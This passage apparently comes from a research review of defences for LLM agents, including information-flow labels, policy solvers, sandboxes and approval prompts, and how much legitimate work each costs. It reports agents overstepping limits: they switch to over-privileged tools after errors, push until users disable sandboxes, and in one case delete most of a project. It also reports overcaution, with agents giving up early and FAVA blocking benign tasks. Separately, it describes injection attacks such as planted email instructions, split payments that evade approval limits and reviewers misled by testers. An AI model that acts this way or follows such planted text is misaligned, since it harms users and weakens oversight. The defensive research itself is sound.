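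Agents still completed nearly as many tasks with the extra protection. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, while agents with the allowlist completed zero to two fewer. In the 80 runs on Toolathlon's smaller set, agents with Sapien completed 43 tasks and unrestricted agents completed 45. The allowlist never did better than Sapien on that set. One reason is that an allowlist must either permit every use of a tool or block the tool entirely. In an AgentDojo task based on an emailed to-do list, the allowlist withheld email altogether, so the agent failed because it couldn't send a reply that the list asked for. Sapien allowed the agent to email only the person who had sent the list.

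More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark depended on what the agent's output meant or on instructions the user had delegated to an untrusted source. For example, an attacker might get the agent to put a false conclusion in a report it was already supposed to write. Rules about order and recipients can't detect this. Sapien can use a second language model to check whether the content is right, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

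### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, whereas a session record treats everything in a session alike. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the strictest label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted report and a stranger's email is untrusted.

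Secrecy labels can also list who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in two rules for sending data. The agent may send data if it chose to do so while working only from trusted material, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. The second rule would stop the office assistant from sending a private file to the wrong colleague. The salary email could still pass under the first rule if the agent had read nothing untrusted. To prevent this, an organisation would have to apply the second rule to every send.

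Labels can quickly become too strict. If the assistant reads ten emails before answering one, the inbox's owner may be the only person allowed to read all ten. The second rule would then stop the assistant from replying to anyone. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting and argues that researchers need principled rules for when a label can safely be relaxed.

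Fides reduces the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format. For an emailed meeting request, the answer could contain only a date and time. A planted instruction could change the date, but it couldn't make the planner attach a private file. This could let the assistant complete some of the 12 external tasks that it still loses under the best session rule. The method doesn't help as much when the right action depends on the whole message, as with an email that says "please do the following".

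With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, some attacks worked even though the planner used variables to hide the text.

The labels also have to follow the data everywhere. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) identifies three ways untrusted material can affect an agent without being copied word for word: the agent may reword it, let it influence a decision, or store it in memory and use it in a later session. Wen's program, NeuroTaint, looks for all three in records of what an agent did. It detected such influence substantially better than Fides in 400 test scenarios, but it can't block a call because it runs after the agent has acted.

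*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check that runs before each outgoing call. Software compares the recipient with the people entitled to the private records involved. If the recipient is unknown, a language model compares the message with those records and looks for paraphrases or coded references. The check allows harmless messages that a strict label would block, but it leaves the final decision to a language model.

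### Approval for one call

The office assistant could ask its user about each of the 12 external sends instead of refusing them. It would ask at least 12 questions a week, and it could still complete all 100 tasks if the user approved every legitimate send. The path would remain open whenever the user approved a harmful send.

The number of times an agent must ask the user for approval depends on what each approval covers. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs, each requiring an action that needs approval. The agent can ask about every action, or ask the user once to endorse the email as trusted. Their agent, Prudentia, can choose either option and plans its work to avoid breaking the rules. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than Fides. But endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision, because if the user misses an eleventh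 job that an attacker has added to the email, the agent will trust that job too.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the smallest request that would supply what a blocked action lacks. Its graph records what the user has authorised, what evidence the agent has, and what follows from each. Suppose a user sets a limit of $100 per fare for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date, which raises that fare from $80 to $120. The graph cancels only the approvals that depended on the old date. The agent asks the user to raise the second passenger's limit and leaves the first passenger's booking alone.

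Let *M* be the set of things a blocked action lacks, and write *m*′ ≺ *m* if *m* follows automatically once the agent has *m*′. The agent requests only

*F* = {*m* ∈ *M* : no *m*′ in *M* satisfies *m*′ ≺ *m*}

For example, a booking might lack a current fare, a total calculated from that fare, and the user's consent to a cancellation fee. The agent looks up the fare, which determines the total, and asks the user for consent. If a business rule forbids the booking, the agent doesn't ask, because the user can't override the rule.

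Wang and colleagues prove that *F* is the unique smallest subset of *M* from which the rest of *M* follows. *F* is the counterpart of a minimal correction set because it adds the least authority instead of removing the least. The result covers only one check and doesn't guarantee the fewest questions overall. For example, the new fare may exceed the user's limit, which would require another question.

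They tested the method on 164 airline and retail tasks with each of three models. Agents made an unauthorised or otherwise unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs without the method and in eight with it. They also compared requesting the smallest set with requesting everything missing. On the 50 airline tasks, requesting the smallest set raised the share that agents completed safely from 68% to 80% for one model and from 56% to 64% for another, and made no difference for the third. Those gains are six and four tasks, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. In a larger controlled test that allowed only four answers per case, agents safely completed 91.7% of cases with the smallest requests and 69.4% with requests for everything missing.

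The main test used simulated users, and the tests involved changing instructions, not attackers. The method also requires developers to specify correctly what each action depends on. If they forget that a refund depends on the fare, an approval based on the old fare may remain valid.

### Splitting work between agents

Dividing permissions between separate agents can do the same job as a session record. One agent could hold m, w and f, and another only h. Together they could do all 50 tasks that don't start from the inbox. If the first agent could also send email and invitations to colleagues, the pair would lose only 12 tasks, the same number as under the best session rule. No software would have to track the order of calls, but the agents couldn't share memory or messages, so the user would have to give the second agent the details for each form directly.

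Splitting the tools between agents may achieve nothing if the agents can communicate, as in AgentFlow's example of search and email. Even separate compartments can fail. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own compartment and language model. The attack planted text in a database that the system consults.

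Strict separation can also keep agents from completing tasks. In Ji and colleagues' tests, task success with IsolateGPT was up to 34% lower than with an unprotected agent. Their own system, SEAgent, lets agents communicate but traces information as it passes between them. It blocked every attack in their benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

Limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the whole task. Wei and Xiong note that two agents allowed one purchase each can buy two things. An administrator therefore has to attach the limit to the task itself. Muruaga's system does this by passing the session's history and remaining budget to every agent that joins the work. A new agent receives only permissions that its parent also holds, and it inherits all the parent's bans. This would prevent the office assistant from regaining a lost permission by starting a more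 powerful agent.

### The price of narrower rules

Narrower rules take more work to write and check. For plain removal, one closure computation shows whether the remaining permissions are safe. A session rule also requires checking every combination of the facts that the software records. The office assistant needs two yes-or-no facts, which give four combinations, but *k* such facts can give as many as 2ᵏ.

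Detailed rules can also be wrong in more ways. In one kind of Sapien error, a rule looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury". In another case, a misspelled argument name left the real argument unrestricted. Agents recovered from most refusals on Toolathlon's long tasks, but on AgentDojo only 17 of 54 refused calls were followed by an allowed one. On the full Toolathlon set, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the allowlist. The whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 with no policy.

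A complete record of an agent's calls can lack the information needed to recognize an unsafe action. Zhu and Wang tested a checker that had the agent's full history and the list of permitted sequences. It still allowed every action in 11 of 48 unsafe cases, because they were unsafe for reasons that neither showed, such as a resource outside the approved limits or out-of-date information.

Tiffany and colleagues point out that limiting arguments does little to restrict a tool that runs arbitrary programs. An administrator can instead isolate such a tool, replace it with several narrower ones, or remove it.

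For the office assistant, the recipient limit looks like the best choice. It loses 16 tasks and needs only an accurate list of colleagues and a mail system that enforces it. The session record would save four more tasks a week, but the administrator would have to trust every label and make sure nothing carried over between sessions. The session record would be worthwhile if the supplier forms were valuable, though a separate agent for the forms would save them too and probably be easier to check.

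## How much useful work do restricted agents lose?

So far we have calculated the office assistant's losses by assuming that a task fails if it needs a missing permission and succeeds otherwise. Real agents also fail at tasks for which they have every permission they need, find ways around missing tools, and sometimes give up after one refusal. Researchers therefore have to measure the loss by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the policy.

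### What to measure

Benign task completion is the share of legitimate tasks an agent finishes under a given policy, usually measured with no attack under way. If a policy lowers it from 79% to 53%, the agent loses 26 percentage points, or about a third of the work it used to finish. The 53% is hard to interpret without the unrestricted rate, because many agents fail a large share of their tasks even with no restrictions.

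Completion under attack is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes when someone has planted instructions in the material it reads. An attack can distract the agent from its task, so a policy that stops attacks can raise this figure while lowering benign completion.

When a restricted agent completes fewer tasks, counting false denials helps to explain why. Without this count, a weak agent's failures can be blamed on a strict policy. A refused call doesn't always make the task fail, because the agent may find another route, as agents restricted by Sapien usually did on long tasks. Faults in the test can also make an agent look weak. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) re-examined a model that an earlier evaluation had judged incapable of using tools. The model was fully capable, and a mismatch in the test environment had caused the earlier result.

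Some research on defences doesn't measure how much useful work agents lose. *Conflux* (2026) presents a formal method for stopping agents from exceeding their authority, but it makes no claim about usefulness because its cautious tracking of data can block legitimate tasks.

### How FAVA decides

FAVA, the program by Zhang and colleagues that authorises agents' actions, shows how a single score can hide a large loss. A language model first reads the task and lists the protected data, the proposed actions and any conditions on them. Ordinary software turns the list into a graph of data sources, tool calls and destinations. The solver Z3 then looks for values of two kinds of true-or-false variable:

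- *H*[*v*, *ℓ*] is true if data with the label *ℓ*, such as "secret", has reached node *v*.
- *A*[*v*, *c*] is true if node *v* receives permission *c*.

Labels spread along the edges of the graph unless a trusted tool, such as one that redacts secrets, removes them. Each forbidden rule names a set of protected labels *L* and a set of permissions *D* that lead to a forbidden destination. For every node *v*, the solver must satisfy

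¬(*H*[*v*, *ℓ*] for every *ℓ* in *L* ∧ *A*[*v*, *c*] for some *c* in *D*)

So no node can both hold the protected data and have permission to send it to the forbidden destination. Rules about order use the same variables. For example, *A*[*v*, commit] can be true only if an earlier node shows that the tests passed.

The solver must grant every permission the proposed action requires, and it grants as few optional ones as it can. The ban is a hard constraint and the preference for fewer permissions is a soft one, as in the MaxSAT encoding for the office assistant. If no solution exists, FAVA blocks the action and returns the offending path as a counterexample.

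Even when there is a solution, FAVA blocks the action if the language model's reading of the task still looks sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. It does this without asking a person. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach, accepting that it would block some legitimate work.

### Why FAVA's overall score misleads

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and scored it by the share of correct decisions, meaning violations it blocked and benign actions it allowed. The last column of the table shows the score a program would get by blocking everything.

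| Test set | Violations blocked | Benign cases allowed | FAVA's score | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

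On OctoBench, a set of coding tasks, FAVA did slightly worse than blocking everything. On OpenAgentSafety, a set of more general agent tasks, a keyword filter blocked all 359 cases, including the 56 benign ones, and tied with FAVA at 303 correct decisions.

The scores come out this way because violations greatly outnumber benign cases. If a share *p* of the cases are violations, and a program blocks a share *b* of those and allows a share *a* of the benign cases, its score is

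*p* · *b* + (1 − *p*) · *a*

On OctoBench, *p* is 92.6%, so a program that blocks everything would gain only 7.4 points by allowing every benign case. In daily use, most of an agent's calls are probably legitimate, so the same program would score far lower.

The score can also put programs in the wrong order. SafeAgent, another system for controlling agents, allowed 13 of OctoBench's 16 benign cases and blocked 174 of the 201 violations. Its score was 86.2%, below FAVA's, although many administrators would prefer it. Averaging the two rates instead of pooling the cases gives SafeAgent 84% and FAVA 52%, where blocking everything gives 50%. (The SafeAgent figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own approximation of that system, so they are a weak guide to the original.)

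FAVA did much better on the two ActPlane sets mainly because it had less to interpret. OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety describe tasks in ordinary language, which the language model often misread. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology that an agent had to format because it treated a quoted offensive remark as new abuse. In others, it mistook a safe local operation for one that sent data outside. The ActPlane traces include evidence of what happened, which FAVA attaches directly to the step that breaks the rule.

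The researchers tested FAVA with parts removed, and the results support this explanation. Without the edges that carry data between steps, FAVA's score fell to 25.8% on OctoBench but stayed at 100% on the traces. The perfect score on the traces therefore shows that FAVA applies a rule correctly once it has the facts, but it is little evidence that FAVA can find them. The solver also took less than a millisecond for a typical check. To reduce the 69 false blocks, Zhang and colleagues would need to improve how FAVA reads tasks or relax its response to ambiguity.

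### CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT on the same tasks

Comparing losses across papers is difficult because the models and tasks differ. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, ran several defences on the same two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Besides Progent, which writes a policy for each task, they included:

- CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, and tracks where each value comes from;
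- DRIFT, which also plans in advance but has a second check that can approve departures from the plan; and
- their own system, AuthGraph, which works out from the request which tools the agent may call and which tool each important argument must come from.

In AuthGraph's main example, a message planted in a hotel listing makes an agent try to book a fraudulent flight. AuthGraph blocks the booking because the flight number came from the hotel search instead of the flight search.

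The table shows the share of tasks completed by agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Defence | AgentDojo, no attack | AgentDojo, under attack | AgentDyn, no attack | AgentDyn, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| CaMeL | 53% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 76% | 61% | 7% | 6% |
| DRIFT | 70% | 62% | 30% | 27% |
| AuthGraph | 76% | 58% | 51% | 47% |

The four defences each cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 40% to at most 2% on each benchmark. On AgentDojo, Progent and AuthGraph each lowered the completion rate for benign tasks by three percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by 26. CaMeL also took about nine times as long as an unprotected agent and used seven times as much text.

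On AgentDojo, agents with Progent, DRIFT or AuthGraph completed more tasks under attack than an unprotected agent did. If a share *x* of tasks met an attack, an agent with Progent would complete more work overall when

0.76 − 0.15*x* > 0.79 − 0.25*x*

which happens when *x* is above 30%. Few agents are likely to meet attacks that often, so in practice Progent would usually cost some work, though not much on tasks like these.

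The loss also depends on the model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT lowered benign completion on AgentDojo by 21 points, from 73% to 52%, compared with nine points on GPT-4o. Progent lowered benign completion to 64%, but completion under attack fell from 43% to 3%. Progent's result on GPT-4o was so different that this drop may come from how the test was set up.

AuthGraph's results need some caution because Wang and colleagues were testing a system they had built. AuthGraph also used GPT-4o for its checks even when the agent ran on the smaller model. The tests excluded attacks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a message, and attacks that corrupt the proper source of an argument, such as the flight search itself.

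### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT lost far more work on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo because AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. The average AgentDyn task takes seven steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

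CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any of the four models in the main test, because its fixed program can't include steps the agent discovers later. That limit comes from the design, so a better model wouldn't remove it. Progent can update its policy, but it struggled to choose the right permissions when there were more tools to choose from. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes. Agents with Progent completed 25% of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% on GPT-4o, even though the unprotected agents did about equally well on both models. AuthGraph lost only two points on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, probably because it can extend its plan during a task.

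Most real workloads probably lie between AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which are close to opposite extremes. Under a fixed plan, an agent asked to pay a named bill loses little useful work, but one asked to "deal with my inbox" could lose nearly all of it.

Open-ended requests are also the easiest for attackers to exploit. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the agent had to choose one based on the content it read. A strict policy therefore often blocks the work that most needs protection. For the office assistant, that work is the half of its tasks that start from the inbox.

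Ma and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted instructions, told only whether each version had worked. Five defences had nearly stopped the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent held up against the rewritten instructions. An organisation can therefore lose useful work by adopting a defence that a persistent attacker can still get past.

#### Results on newer models

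Li and colleagues focused on older models because newer ones have probably trained on the standard attacks. This is a good reason to distrust newer models' results under attack, but not their task completion rates when nobody is attacking. The researchers also tested eight other models and report that the defences remain ineffective on GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks. More capable models weren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. Adding protective instructions to the prompt was the most effective single defence, but its effect on completed work varied between models.

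Better models can still lose a noticeable amount of work. The 13.9-point drop that Muruaga measured on AgentDojo was with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When two layers disagree

An agent can also lose useful work because parts of its policy are incompatible. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) studied a system that stops an agent from approving its own actions. One component drafts an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, a third component runs it, and an auditor reviews the records. An operating-system sandbox also limits where the agent can write.

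The tests included 54 ordinary tasks, and the policy gate refused none of them. With the sandbox added, the system appeared to complete only 43. Jing checked the 11 denials by hand and found that five were errors in the sandbox simulation, which had treated file reads as writes. After correction, the system completed 48 of the 54 tasks, or 88.9%.

Jing traced the other six denials to a mismatch between the gate's and the sandbox's write permissions. The gate allowed writing to the workspace and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder, so the gate could approve a task that the sandbox then refused. An administrator could recover such tasks by expanding where the sandbox allows writing, if that is safe. Otherwise, narrowing the gate's list of writable locations would at least make the refusal come earlier.

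The sandbox was still valuable. Of 117 attempts to get around the rules, 36 succeeded without it and nine with it. Checking the failures on benign tasks one by one showed that agents lost less useful work to the sandbox than it first appeared, and that some of this loss was avoidable.

Measuring security alone can be misleading. In an early version, a programming error made two parts of the gate fail every time, and the gate treated each failure as a denial. This made the system look stricter and therefore safer, so a test that counted only blocked attacks would have given it a better score.

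Jing's figures count every request for approval as granted. In a separate test, three language models judged actions themselves and were told to seek approval for anything dangerous. By this count, Claude Opus 5 let 29 of 30 benign cases proceed, but it asked for confirmation in 28% of its calls on those cases, so it would have completed much less with nobody there to answer. The instruction also gave little protection. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59.

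### What agents do when a tool fails

A restricted agent that can't use one tool may try a more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the ToolPrivBench benchmark. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can do the job. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error.

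Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but tool failures made it more likely to. It chose a high-privilege tool first in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this behaviour. One such method cut a small Qwen model's harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised its unnecessary use of powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

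Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether labels would help by running the same scenarios on eight models with a note added to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried instructing the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of scenarios the model completed, and the second is the share it completed without using any high-privilege tool.

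| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% / 18.8% | 66.9% / 50.9% | 19.9% / 11.9% |
| Labels | 94.5% / 21.5% | 62.1% / 52.4% | 20.6% / 14.7% |
| Instruction | 93.0% / 39.5% | 73.7% / 68.9% | 32.0% / 30.0% |
| Both | 90.4% / 51.1% | 68.2% / 65.8% | 23.3% / 20.0% |

Qwen had a far higher completion rate than the other two models, but it did most of its work with tools it didn't need. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. That was cautious, but every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, so Claude could have safely completed more work.

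Labels alone often delayed the use of powerful tools without preventing it. They reduced the share of scenarios in which Qwen used a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in most of the scenarios that accounted for this drop, the model tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the powerful one. The instruction was more effective, probably because it told the model to retry.

A drop in risky calls can be misleading if the model also completes less work. With labels, a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, reduced its use of high-privilege tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its completion rate also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%. In 296 scenarios, it called tools that didn't exist, up from 96 without labels.

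These experiments used temporary errors. An agent may respond differently when it learns that a policy has refused a call, and retrying that call wouldn't help. Still, an administrator who removes a narrow tool but leaves a broad one should expect some agents to switch. If the office assistant lost e but gained a shell that could send email, it might well use the shell to reply. A repair that closes every unsafe path in a correct model remains safe whichever remaining tools the agent uses. But the list of lost tasks may include tasks that some agents can complete another way, and omit tasks that others fail to complete because they stop early.

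### Does making changes minimal save useful work?

No published study appears to separate the effect of provably minimal permission changes from that of restriction in general. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) comes closest. It gives an agent exactly the functions that a known solution to its task uses. The agent runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs about how it enforces permissions.

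Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o-mini. In one condition the agent could call every function, and in the other it could call only those in the benchmark's reference solution. The model saw the same list of functions in both conditions, so only the permissions differed.

| | Every function | Only the reference functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
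| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |

Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant. But the comparison without attacks used only 37 tasks, each run three times, so it could easily have missed a real loss of ten points. Some tasks may have failed because the model chose a different route from the reference solution and the kernel refused a call. Hiding the unavailable functions from the model might have prevented some of those failures. The attacks that still succeeded used only functions the task needed, such as the one for sending money.

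The experiment compares an exact grant with no restriction. Measuring the value of exactness would also require a restrictive but inexact policy. The reference solution is only one way to do each task, and nobody has proved that it needs the fewest permissions. Other studies have similar gaps. PRISM's comparison with usage logs tests two ways of choosing tools, while MiniScope and AuthBench measure how closely a choice matches the right permissions. FAVA minimises optional permissions, but Zhang and colleagues never tested it with that feature switched off.

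A direct test would run one agent under several policies that all close every unsafe path, only some of them minimal. Judging by the office assistant, the results could be mixed. Removing m in addition to the minimal set {e, h, c} loses no further tasks, but removing f instead of m raises the weekly loss from 54 tasks to 85. Removing only the minimal set {m, f} loses 81, so a poorly chosen minimal set can lose almost as many tasks as a policy that removes more permissions than necessary.

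## How do practitioners weigh lost usefulness against closed risk?

An organisation that knows how many tasks a restriction will block still has to decide whether the added safety is worth it. It often leaves much of that decision to users, who approve or refuse an agent's actions one at a time. The best evidence on how users decide comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

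### How carefully users review prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but they may have found those plans unsuitable rather than dangerous.

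A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but these factors don't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the automatic reviewer.

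Approval prompts also often give users little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine whatever the script does.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners' decisions about agent requests depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They checked less under time pressure or when they trusted the agent. In Anthropic's usage data, reported in *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, but interrupting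 prevents damage only if the user notices the problem in time.

### What happens when restrictions get in the way

Users who find prompts or restrictions too disruptive often switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

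*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In some, a sandbox blocked legitimate work such as running tests or building a project, and the agent kept asking to run commands outside it until some users disabled the sandbox. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports. Because the reports all describe failures, they can't show how often restrictions lead to harm.

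Milder complaints are about wasted time and money. In *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes Codex repeatedly trying a command in the sandbox, failing, and then asking for wider access. Another user had the same problem and decided to accept it. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asks whether OpenAI's automatic reviewer counts against paid usage and how to disable it.

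### Replacing most prompts

One remedy is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and review only what crosses its boundary. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

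OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox and has a separate agent review actions that would go outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Requiring manual approval for every action outside the sandbox would have caused 720 interruptions.

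In Anthropic's tests, automatic review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic considers automatic review a clear improvement for people who bypass permissions, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer.

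Reducing approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker splits a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always worked when the policy didn't limit the total and never worked when it did. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need review. It suggests allowing a specific command, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of a whole programming language.

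### Letting users write the rules

Users could also set rules before they start a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

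Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in the third group wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

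| Who decided | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule writers and the model-first group was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

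The rules gave little protection because most left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting any required one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

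Yan can't say why people in this group approved more. Participants' decisions had no real consequences, and four broad categories may have been too crude for firm rules. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group, though the result was similar without them. All three groups reported about the same sense of control, so users' confidence in a permission system isn't good evidence that it protects them.

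Software could instead learn to predict users' choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations. Their model predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy on its high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices, and examples from one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8%.

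A model can correctly predict what a user would approve and still grant an unsafe permission. A model trained on the choices of Yan's participants would learn to approve much of the overreach, and one trained on responses to real prompts might learn from the choices of tired users. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Prediction seems more useful for deciding what to ask users about than for overriding a safety rule.

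### The break-even calculation

In principle, an administrator should accept a restriction if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the work and approvals it costs:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *L* > *v* · *t* + *k* · *a*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the weekly probabilities of a leak before and after the change, and *L* is the cost of a leak. The change loses *t* tasks a week, each worth *v*, and requires *a* approvals, each costing *k*.

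Suppose each of the office assistant's tasks is worth $5 and a leak would cost $500,000. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. Removing every outward channel loses 54 tasks, or $270 a week. It pays if it lowers the weekly leak probability by more than

270 ÷ 500,000 = 0.054 percentage points

The narrowest repair, the session rule that refuses only external sends, loses 12 tasks, or $60. It pays above 0.012 points.

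A restriction that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than a narrower one. Suppose the weekly leak probability is 0.1%, and removing the channels eliminates all of that risk while the narrowest repair eliminates four-fifths. Removing the channels prevents $500 of expected loss for a net gain of $230, compared with $400 and a net gain of $340 for the narrowest repair. Because removing the channels costs $210 more, it is the better choice only if the narrowest repair leaves a weekly leak probability above 0.042%.

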